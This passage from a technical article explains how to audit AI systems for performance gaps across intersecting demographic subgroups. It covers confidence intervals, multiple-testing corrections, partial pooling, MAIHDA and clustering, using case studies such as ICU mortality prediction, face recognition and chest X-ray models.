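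The controlled study also tried giving each subgroup its own threshold, which cut the gap in sensitivity from 20–23 percentage points to less than 3. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean the worst-served group benefited. Lowering that group's threshold would catch more of its deaths, but the gap would also shrink if the best-served group's threshold were raised and more of its deaths were missed.

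### Balancing all three attributes at once

Al Noman and colleagues tried to avoid side effects by balancing ethnicity, sex and insurance together. They trained the network on all the data, then retrained only its final layers on a smaller set with the same number of patients from each of the 30 combinations. They did not balance the number of deaths because they wanted to isolate the effect of representation. They compared this version with the original network, one that did not receive the demographic attributes, one trained with reweighting, and one whose probabilities they had only rescaled.

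Reweighting looked best on false alarms. Its false positive rate was close to zero for every ethnic group, sex and type of insurance, so there was almost no gap between groups. It also had high accuracy and AUROC. But its typical sensitivity was only about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with 70% to 96% for the other versions. It had reduced the gap in false alarms by raising very few alarms, and as a result it missed more deaths in every group.

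The failure did not show up in accuracy because deaths were uncommon. A model that predicted survival for everyone in the test set would have been right 89% of the time. The high AUROC suggests that the reweighted network still ranked patients by risk well, so a threshold below 50% might have caught many of the deaths it missed. Al Noman and colleagues therefore say the versions make different kinds of errors and do not call one best, which would require deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed death.

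*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* suggests the problem is widespread. It reviewed 63 fairness measures from 42 studies and found too much reliance on threshold-dependent measures and too little attention to intersections of demographic groups and uncertainty.

The balanced version did better than the reweighted one. Its typical false positive rate fell from 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for both Medicaid patients and those with other insurance, while sensitivity stayed at about 80% or higher. The gap between Medicare and the other groups narrowed because the rate fell for all three and fell most for Medicare patients.

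However, balancing to the size of the smallest group discards most of the data. The smallest combination had 9 of the 4,400 patients in the test set. If it was equally rare in the training set, it contributed about 37 of the 17,883 stays, and the balanced set would have had only about 1,100 stays, with perhaps 130 deaths.

The results for combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance cover only the balanced version of the network, so they cannot show whether its 40% sensitivity for Black women with other insurance was better or worse than the original's.

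## Telling a real subgroup difference from chance

The strongest objection to fine-grained evaluation is that an auditor who divides people finely enough will find some group that looks badly served, even if the system works equally well for everyone.

Suppose a system errs on 10% of the people in every group, and an auditor tests 100 people from each of 26 groups, the number that Movva and colleagues compared in Boston. Luck will push each measured rate above or below 10%, typically by about one standard error:

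√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

If 26 groups all have the same true rate, the highest and lowest measured rates will still lie about four standard errors apart on average. With a standard error of about 3 points, an auditor should expect a gap of about 12 points between the groups that appear best and worst served.

Small samples can also hide a real gap. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size. To distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power, an auditor needs this many people in each group:

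n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. A false negative rate is calculated only from people who had the outcome. About 6% of the Boston visits ended in death or intensive care, so 430 such cases would take about 7,200 visits. Only 8 of the 26 groups had that many visits.

### Intervals for figures already met

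A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. With these intervals, some of the gaps in earlier audits look real, and others could be due to chance.

Microsoft's and Face++'s gender classifiers made no errors on the roughly 27 lighter-skinned South African women in the parliamentary portraits. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time (0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06), so the perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%. Even at that rate a gap would remain, because the same services misclassified 24% and 36% of darker-skinned South African women.

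The interaction in Microsoft's results on all the portraits is also unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the four groups' squared standard errors, or 2.9 points, so the interaction of 13.1 points has an interval of about 7 to 19 points. Interactions are harder to detect than simple gaps because they combine the noise of four groups rather than two. With groups of equal size and similar error rates, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people in total as detecting a gap of the same size between two groups.

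The intensive-care network that Al Noman and colleagues tested flagged 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare and 2 of 5 among Black women with other insurance. The usual interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for such small numbers. For 17 of 18, it would reach 105%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

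It runs from 0.74 to 0.99 for the first group and from 0.12 to 0.77 for the second, so the two overlap slightly.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that a difference is due to chance. A direct test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. The network missed 4 of the 23 deaths. If insurance made no difference, at least three of those misses would fall among the five women with other insurance about 2% of the time. But this is the largest difference among the three combinations of Black patients with at least five deaths each. Those combinations form three pairs, and multiplying the 2% by three to correct for picking the largest difference gives 6%, so the evidence of a gap is suggestive at best.

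The same network's false alarms in the "Other" ethnic category are better evidence of a real difference. It wrongly flagged 82 of 232 survivors on Medicare and 61 of 270 with other insurance, a gap of 13 percentage points with an interval of about 5 to 21.

In the British test of police face recognition, Black women's false positive identification rate was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the 0.4% measured for Black men. If the laboratory spread its searches evenly, it ran about 590 for the 60 Black women, and 590 independent searches would give a standard error of 1.2 points. The reported error is probably larger because searches using photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together.

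### Resampling the test data

For some measures, such as the difference between two AUROCs, an interval has no simple formula. The bootstrap works for almost any measure:

1. Draw a new sample from the people tested, of the same size and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the gap in the new sample.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Put the results in order and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

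The auditor has to resample people, not recordings or photographs. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed an earlier test of speech recognition software from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The test used 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

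The bootstrap also fails in very small groups. If a system made no errors on 27 people, every resample will contain no errors, and the interval will run from 0% to 0%. In tests on hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for small groups missed the true value much more often than they should. When they instead estimated the variance of individual results from all groups together and divided it by each group's size, the intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time.

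According to *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, most advice on comparing performance concerns two models tested on the same patients. Those comparisons can pair each patient's results from the two models. Results from two different groups of patients cannot be paired this way, so the same methods do not apply.

### Testing many groups at once

If an auditor tests 26 groups that do not differ, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Movva and colleagues applied an equivalent correction by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests.

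The correction makes real gaps harder to find, as the table shows for a gap between error rates of 5% and 10%.

| Number of tests | Required p-value | People per group for 80% power | Power with 430 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 430 | 80% |
| 26 | 0.0019 | 860 | 38% |
| 312 | 0.00016 | 1,170 | 16% |

An auditor with 430 people per group who corrected for 312 tests, as Movva and colleagues did, would miss five out of six gaps of this size.

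The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, while Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then flags the gap with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every gap that has a smaller p-value. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method flags the first three gaps. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

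Some auditors skip testing and flag any gap above a fixed size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared a 10-point cutoff with a test that adapts to group size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Their test uses a standard formula for large groups. For small ones, it simulates many sets of true rates that fit the observed counts and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. They trained classifiers on records of American criminal defendants and on US census data, repeating each experiment with 20 random splits. For one small group of defendants, the cutoff flagged unfair treatment in about half the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the adaptive test never flagged it. In a large census group, the adaptive test detected a gap of under 10 points that the cutoff missed.

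### Why measures of spread exaggerate

An auditor with dozens of groups may summarize the differences in one number, such as the gap between best and worst or the variance of the groups' rates. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that six such measures all overstate the true differences, because noise spreads the measured rates apart. In the example with 26 groups, the true variance is zero, but the measured rates will have a variance of about 0.0009 (0.03²).

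For the variance, the excess is equal to the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so the auditor can subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero. Without the correction, dividing the same people into more groups makes a system look less fair, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a text classifier treats 40 languages more unequally than 15 age bands. To avoid this bias, Movva and colleagues shrank their coarse groups before comparing the spread within and between them.

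Bootstrapping the corrected variance brings the bias back, because the original sample already contains noise and each resample adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from the variance computed on each resample. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True accuracy | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
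|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

In a model that predicted income from 1994 census records, the uncorrected intervals suggested that the true positive rate varied by race and by age. After two corrections, the intervals included zero, so the apparent differences could have been noise. The smallest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data.

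### Borrowing information from other groups

Estimating every group separately gives wild results for small groups, while one average for everyone hides the gaps. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each group's rate toward the average, and pulls harder when the group has less data. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses this formula:

estimate = μ + w(Z − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Z is the group's measured rate, n its size and μ the average across groups. σ² measures how much individual results vary, and τ² how much the groups' true rates vary. The weight w is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a tiny one.

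In the study by Al Noman and colleagues, the network flagged 335 of the 419 deaths in the ten largest combinations.

1. The average of Z(1 − Z), weighted by deaths, gives σ² = 0.146.
2. The sum of n(Z − 335/419)² over the ten groups is 5.92. Noise alone would produce about 9 × 0.146 = 1.31. Dividing the remaining 4.6 by 356, a figure that depends only on the group sizes, gives τ² = 0.0129.
3. The average of the ten sensitivities, weighted by their reliability, gives μ = 0.828.
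4. For Black women with other insurance, σ²/n is 0.146/5 = 0.029, so w = 0.0129/(0.0129 + 0.029) = 0.31. The estimate is 0.828 + 0.31 × (0.400 − 0.828) = 0.70.

| | Deaths flagged | Measured sensitivity | Weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, other insurance | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.31 | 70% |
| Black women, Medicare | 17 of 18 | 94% | 0.61 | 90% |
| White men, Medicare | 79 of 101 | 78% | 0.90 | 79% |

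Pooling cuts the gap between the two groups of Black women from 54 points to 20. The first estimate is still uncertain, with a rough interval of 51% to 88% that does not include the uncertainty in τ².

Structured regression, the method Herlihy and colleagues proposed, can use what a group has in common with others. A program describes each group by its race, sex and age, by a marker for that exact combination, and optionally by other facts, such as its patients' average number of earlier hospital stays. It then chooses weights θ for these features to minimize

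Σ (1/σₐ²)(θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ Σ|θⱼ|

where φₐ lists the features of group a, Zₐ is the group's measured rate and σₐ is its standard error. The first part keeps the estimates close to the measured rates, especially for large groups. The second part penalizes every weight that is not zero. With λ = 0, the method returns the measured rates, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same average. The program tries several values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts data it has set aside.

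Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. They took the model's performance on 73,988 admissions as the truth, then drew samples of 5,000 and estimated performance for 32 combinations of race, age and sex. In one sample, nearly half the combinations had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a related classical method were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. Structured regression also produced intervals up to 20% narrower that still contained the true value as often as they should. A competing Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

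### Separating added effects from interactions

Epidemiologists and education researchers use a related method, MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). It treats each combination of attributes as a cluster of people, much as education researchers treat a school as a cluster of pupils. *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022), a study of students in London, describes MAIHDA as fitting two models in turn.

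The first model ignores what the combinations have in common. It gives person i in combination j the outcome

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where β₀ is the overall average, uⱼ is how far the combination differs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the person's own deviation. The variance of uⱼ, called V₁, measures how much the combinations differ. If V₁ is small compared with the variance of eᵢⱼ, knowing a person's combination says little about that person's outcome, which is what "discriminatory accuracy" refers to.

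The second model adds separate effects for each attribute, such as sex and race. Now uⱼ is only the interaction, the part those effects don't explain, and its variance V₂ is usually smaller than V₁. The separate effects account for (V₁ − V₂)/V₁ of the variance between combinations, or 85% if V₁ is 0.0100 and V₂ is 0.0015. MAIHDA also shrinks each uⱼ toward zero, so the estimate for a combination with little data moves toward the prediction for its race, sex and other attributes rather than toward the average for everyone.

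The method can also split coarse groups. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) used it to estimate physics test scores for 19 subgroups of Asian students.

The choice of scale matters here too. For yes-or-no outcomes such as errors, researchers commonly use MAIHDA to model the logarithm of the odds. In the earlier example with error rates of 2%, 6% and 8%, adding the effects on that scale predicts an error rate of 21% for Black women. Their actual rate of 18% is below that prediction but above the 12% predicted by adding percentage points.

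Simulations give mixed evidence on how well MAIHDA avoids mistaking chance for a real difference. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) describes a 2022 simulation study in which MAIHDA estimated outcomes for combinations of attributes at least as accurately as every other method under every condition. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could detect interactions. They took language models' answers to personality questionnaires about 10,000 fictional Indians, kept the effect of each attribute and removed every interaction. MAIHDA still flagged at least one interaction among 738 pairs of attribute values in 97% of the datasets. When the researchers planted real interactions, it found 76% of them, but only 28% of the interactions it flagged were real.

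Both results can be true, because shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but MAIHDA as Rahul and colleagues ran it does not limit the chance of a false alarm across hundreds of groups. The test was also severe, since rounding the answers to whole points created about three small interactions per dataset. In addition, they ran MAIHDA on only 30 datasets.

Rahul and colleagues found a more basic mistake in audits of language models. Many auditors report an intersectional effect whenever a combination differs more from the average than either attribute does alone, but this can happen even if the two attributes don't interact and their effects simply add. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, adding these effects puts a Muslim woman √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. On data without interactions, a common version of this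 rule wrongly flagged 66 of the 738 pairs on average.

Their alternative predicts each answer from the separate effects, then measures how far each pair departs from the prediction. To estimate how large these departures can be by chance, a program randomly flips the sign of each person's leftover deviation and measures again, 2,000 times. It flags a pair only if it is more extreme than the most extreme pair in 95% of those runs. Before rounding, this method made an average of 0.09 false flags per dataset and found 84% of the planted interactions. After rounding, it found 78% but made at least one false flag in 20% of the datasets.

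On the real answers of 13 open models, the new method flagged 3.0% of pairs and the common rule flagged 7.1%. Only about nine pairs per model were flagged by both. Research on people also suggests that large interactions are unusual. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) reports that in American opinion surveys from 2017 to 2021, the average answers of groups defined by several attributes were close to the sum of the separate effects, though groups became more distinctive as attributes were added.

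### When caution hides a real gap

Each of these safeguards makes it easier to overlook a group that a system really fails. A nonsignificant result may mean only that the sample was small. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in the diabetes model's false negative rate, but concluded that their samples were too small to show whether the model treated all groups equally. The British laboratory, by contrast, took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that Idemia's face recognition algorithm was equitable.

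Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can show that the system disadvantages it. At that rejection rate, 35 applicants would all be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025), which is the limit in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

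Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into "other", which hides how AI systems treat them. Rahul and colleagues first tested only combinations of caste and social class with at least 50 fictional people, which excluded 47 combinations. They then wrote sets of descriptions that were identical except for caste and class, and found an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models. This approach works for language models because auditors can invent as many people as they need, but a hospital can't invent patients with known outcomes.

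Pooling can also hide a gap. If the network's true sensitivity for Black women with other insurance were 40%, the pooled estimate from five deaths would still average about 70%. Partial pooling is more accurate overall but least accurate for a small group that is truly unusual, the kind an intersectional audit is meant to find. Publishing the measured rate and its interval beside the pooled estimate lets readers see how much of the estimate comes from other groups.

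Developers who correct models face the same dilemma. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers trained a model on 500 German credit records divided into 32 subgroups of about 16 people. Almost none of the gaps between subgroups were statistically significant. Penalizing all of them raised the model's prediction error, measured by log loss, from about 0.53 to 0.69, the score of a model that predicts a 50% probability for everyone. The researchers' method mainly penalizes the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, and it kept the error at about 0.53. They acknowledge that it will leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected if the data cannot confirm it.

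The choice then depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast two rules for deciding whether a system performs well enough for every group. The "optimist" presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, while the "pessimist" presumes that it does not. Both calculate the range

m ± 1.64√(m(1 − m)/n)

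where m is the group's measured performance. The optimist passes the system if the top of the range reaches the required level, and the pessimist only if the bottom does. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of 70%. For Black women with other insurance, the range runs from 4% to 76%, so the optimist passes the network and the pessimist fails it. For white men on Medicare, the range is 71% to 85%, and both pass it.

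Like Molina and Loiseau, Himmelreich and colleagues object to the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues, and they add that it can discourage developers from collecting data. A group that makes up 1% of the data and has an accuracy 70 points below average scores only 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the score worsens to 0.14. The optimist's rule could also reward a developer for testing few people. In experiments on 18 benchmark datasets, however, the optimist's score generally rose with more data, because the models improved.

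The pessimist's rule protects small groups but requires far more data than most audits have. A group with a measured sensitivity of 80% would need at least 44 deaths to pass at the 70% level. Of the 30 combinations in the study by Al Noman and colleagues, only three had that many, and all three were groups of white patients.

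## Choosing which groups to test

Each attribute that an auditor adds multiplies the number of groups and shrinks most of them. Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate this with Europe, where many national and ethnic groups are already small. Three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, without counting age. Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes 430 people per group, so an audit of all these groups would need more than 1.1 million people.

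Auditors cannot test every group, so they have to choose. They have based their choices on anti-discrimination law, on the traits that seem to affect a system's output and, more recently, on clustering algorithms.

### Groups the law protects

One way to choose groups is to use those protected by anti-discrimination law. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to every combination of protected attributes, so a person's chance of getting a loan, for example, should be similar whatever their gender, race and nationality.

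A list of legally protected groups is public, so a developer cannot quietly drop a group that its product serves badly. The list also matches the claims that people can bring to court. But it changes slowly. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, points out that protection against discrimination by sexual orientation or gender identity is fairly new in both American and international law. An auditor who relied on the legal list a few decades ago would have left out sexual orientation and gender identity.

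*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* objects to how AI researchers use anti-discrimination law to choose groups. It cites legal scholars who argue that the law looks for acts by individual perpetrators and overlooks the conditions people live in. It also notes that researchers who start from the list of legally protected characteristics often cite Crenshaw, who argued that the law had failed Black women.

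Courts may also refuse to combine the attributes on the list, as the district court did in the General Motors case. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) mentions the case of David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin. The college's pension scheme paid a pension to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Irish law did not recognize same-sex couples until Parris was over 60. In 2016 the European Court of Justice found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that combining the two grounds could not support a claim that neither supported alone.

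### Traits that affect the output

An auditor can instead group people by whatever the software responds to. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type, partly because racial categories differ between countries. *CIFA* adds the conditions of the photograph. It examines two kinds of gender classifier trained on three public collections of faces. For two collections, it sorts the pictures into low, medium and high brightness and sharpness. For the third, a collection of celebrity faces, it uses existing labels such as eyeglasses, hats, makeup and blur. It crosses these conditions with demographic labels such as race and age.

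The table shows the results for one of the two classifiers.

| Collection | Accuracy, all faces | Worst single condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright pictures) | 65.91% |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (poor image quality) | 71.74% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blurry pictures) | 91.43% |

In the first two collections, the worst combination of person and picture did far worse than any condition alone. In the last row, the worst combination scored higher than the blurry celebrity pictures as a whole, which scored 89.31%. A group's accuracy is an average over its subgroups, so some subgroup of the blurry pictures must have scored 89.31% or less. The audit must have left that subgroup out, either because it was too small or because the combinations did not include blur.

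*CIFA* excludes groups below a minimum size but does not state the minimum. The smallest group that can have an accuracy of 65.91% has 44 people, with 29 right answers and 15 wrong. If the group was that small, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 51% to 78%. At the overall error rate, the classifier would have made about three errors on 44 people, so chance is unlikely to explain all 15. The true gap is probably smaller than 26 points, though, because the researchers picked the worst of many groups.

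The researchers then tried several corrections. Giving rare combinations more weight in training raised the lowest accuracy on UTKFace to 74.19%. No number of correct predictions out of 44 gives that percentage, so a different group had probably become the worst. Training the classifier to do as well as possible on its worst group narrowed the gap more, from 26 points to 17, but lowered overall accuracy from 92.34% to 89.41%. No method worked best on every collection.

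This kind of audit gives a developer a problem to fix, such as errors on pictures taken in strong light. It works only for traits that someone thought to record or measure.

### Groups that a clustering algorithm finds

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (October 2026) used an algorithm to form the groups. They trained a neural network on 178,684 chest X-rays from a Stanford collection to recognize an enlarged heart, and tested it on 22,281 others.

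Evaluation by recorded attributes turned up modest gaps. Accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women. It was 0.87 for white patients, 0.86 for Asian patients and 0.83 for Black patients, and it was 0.91 for patients up to 60 and 0.84 for older ones. The researchers then looked for groups in four steps:

1. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The researchers condensed the list.
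2. They added the network's own prediction for that X-ray.
3. Using a separate set of 22,263 images, a program looked for 15 groups whose members resembled one another.
4. The program assigned each test image to the group it fitted best. Only then did the researchers check the predictions against the diagnoses.

In the third step, the program looks for the groups that make the data most probable, which means making this sum as large as possible:

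Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | group j) × P(ŷᵢ | group j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the description of image i, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction for it, and γ sets how much the predictions count relative to appearance. Because the grouping does not use diagnoses, a hospital can sort new patients who have not been diagnosed yet, but the groups reflect appearance and predictions rather than errors.

The table shows six of the 15 groups. Specificity is the share of images without an enlarged heart that the network correctly cleared.

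| What the images had in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| High predicted scores | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| High predicted scores, pacemakers, Pacific Islander patients | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Women, high predicted scores, tubes or other devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
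| Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Beam passing from back to front | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups defined by recorded attributes. Membership in the 15 groups was most strongly linked to how staff had taken the image, such as whether it was a front or side view and which way the beam passed through the chest. A beam that enters from the front magnifies the heart's shadow, so radiologists prefer the opposite direction for judging the heart's size. Sex had only a mild influence, and only on five groups. Pacific Islander was the only ethnic category with a significant link to any group.

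### How much of the contrast is real

Much of the range in accuracy comes from differences in how common the disease was. Between 8% and 61% of the images in each discovered group showed an enlarged heart, compared with 10% to 24% in the groups defined by recorded attributes. The network misses more than half of enlarged hearts but clears 94% of the other images, so its accuracy falls as the disease becomes more common. Suppose it had exactly the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Its accuracy in the groups with the least and the most disease would then be

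0.47 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.90

0.47 × 0.61 + 0.94 × 0.39 = 0.65

The network could therefore produce nearly the whole observed range without doing better or worse on any group in either respect.

Bissoto and colleagues reply that sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend on how common the disease is, also varied. After correction for multiple tests, sensitivity differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups and specificity in 10. But the clustering can create such differences because it sorts images partly by predicted score. If a group contains only images that the network called positive, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, however good the network is.

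The group with an accuracy of 0.61 comes close to this. The network called nearly every image in it positive, and 61% of them did show an enlarged heart. The overall figures imply that about 15% of all test images showed one and that about 58% of the network's positive calls were right. The worst group in the study may therefore be little more than the set of X-rays that the network flags. It was the only group whose AUROC, at 0.67, differed significantly from that of the other images, but a group with a narrow range of high scores would tend to have a low AUROC anyway.

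The results for men with a high body mass index are more worrying. The network cleared healthy images in this group about as often as in others, but it found only about 10% (±10 percentage points) of the enlarged hearts. Evaluation by sex or by body mass index alone did not reveal the problem. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a hospital send these patients' images to a radiologist.

Several groups remain unexplained. Two consisted of patients with tubes or other devices, but the network found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Two groups of side views differed in accuracy by 6 points. The collection records more than 80 attributes, but Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a specialist look through the images for something that nobody recorded.

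They also tested whether the method could find known groups by adding a white line, a hospital tag, both or neither to the X-rays. The algorithm separated all four combinations without any information about the marks. On the unaltered images, the groups changed when the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images. The new groups included some linked to lung disease and one of older patients in whom the network found only 17% of enlarged hearts, but none linked to body mass index. The researchers had also set the number of groups at 15 beforehand. An auditor who uses clustering still makes choices that affect which patients are grouped together, and these choices are harder for outsiders to question than a list of ethnic categories.

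A group found this way can still be useful to a developer. Many images in the pacemaker group did contain a pacemaker, which suggested that the device was misleading the network. Retraining with extra attention to that group raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

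Bissoto and colleagues present clustering as a complement to demographic evaluation. A hospital can use clustering to find images on which a network performs poorly, but it still has to check whether those images come mostly from patients of one ethnic group.

### Is there a right place to stop?

Kong argues that researchers who define fairness as equal statistics across subgroups have no good place to stop dividing people into smaller groups. She imagines a company whose hiring software has learned from 25 years of records to prefer white men to Asian women. Equalizing hiring rates across combinations of race and sex would address that preference. But suppose that Asian men on work visas who had studied on the East Coast usually did well at the company, while Asian men with US citizenship who had studied on the West Coast seldom did. The software would learn to prefer the first group, and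 an auditor would have to decide whether this was discrimination or coincidence.

An auditor who keeps splitting groups eventually reaches single individuals, on whom a system's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. But Kong argues that stopping earlier is arbitrary and repeats the fairness gerrymandering that finer groups were meant to prevent. She objects in particular to testing only groups large enough for reliable statistics, as Kearns and colleagues and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed. A group may be small in the data because of the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

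Some groups do not appear in the data. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar whom airport body scanners regularly flag. The operator has to press a button for "male" or "female", and Costanza-Chock's body does not match the machine's norm for either. Nobody can calculate the false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers from the scanner's records, because the scanner has no nonbinary category. Kong concludes that which groups matter is a political question that statistics cannot settle.

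She also thinks that dividing people into finer groups misses what intersectionality was about, which is how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. Face datasets contain few Black women partly because technology companies employ few of them and partly because low-paid workers gather the images under instructions they cannot question. Reporting a separate error rate for Black women does not change these hiring and working conditions.

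Her last objection is that equal treatment of groups can be unfair. If a philosophy department has 30 white male applicants and 3 Black female applicants and admits a third of each group, it takes 10 white men and 1 Black woman. Black women would remain rare in a field where, by a 2016 estimate, only about 40 had ever earned a doctorate in the United States. Kong argues that a fair algorithm might have to favor them. This argument applies better to admissions, where places are limited, than to diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent a correct diagnosis for another.

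*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* offers some evidence that the field has narrowed the idea as Kong describes. Its researchers checked 30 AI papers against questions drawn from intersectionality scholarship. Of these, 97% dealt in some way with overlapping groups, but only 53% discussed power and 57% social context. One paper created its intersectional groups by joining two data columns, ethnicity and marital status, into a variable called "EthnicMarital". The percentages are rough because the researchers found the papers through a single search phrase, and in many cases only one person rated a paper.

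### Replies to the objection

Some researchers accept that no single level of detail is the right one. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) proposes examining groups at every level, from single attributes to full combinations, and showing how fairness at one level relates to fairness at another. The auditor then doesn't have to pick a level but still has to pick the attributes, and the most specific groups still contain very few people.

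Himmelreich and colleagues would require a system to work well enough for every group (sufficiency) instead of equally well for all groups (equality). This standard partly answers Kong's complaint about equal rates, since a required sensitivity of 70% does not depend on how any other group fares. It still does not settle which groups to test.

Kong's dilemma matters most for anyone who wants to certify a system as fair, because that claim covers every group, including those nobody tested. It matters much less for an audit that finds a failure. Researchers could find that Microsoft's classifier got one in five darker-skinned women wrong without first testing women by age, disability or visa status. But if an audit finds no gap, that result applies only to the groups it tested.

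Kanubala and Valera tested part of Kong's criticism. They generated artificial loan decisions in which they controlled the source of the bias. In some versions, gender and race each lowered a person's chances and the effects added up, while in others only the combination mattered. They applied four published measures of intersectional unfairness, including those of Kearns and colleagues and Foulds and colleagues. The measures responded much more strongly to the added effects than to the combination alone, and one could not distinguish the two.

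Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures do not match the legal and theoretical idea of intersectional discrimination. This is a serious defect for a court or researcher who needs to know the kind of discrimination, but it matters less to an auditor looking for the people a system serves worst, whether or not an interaction is involved.

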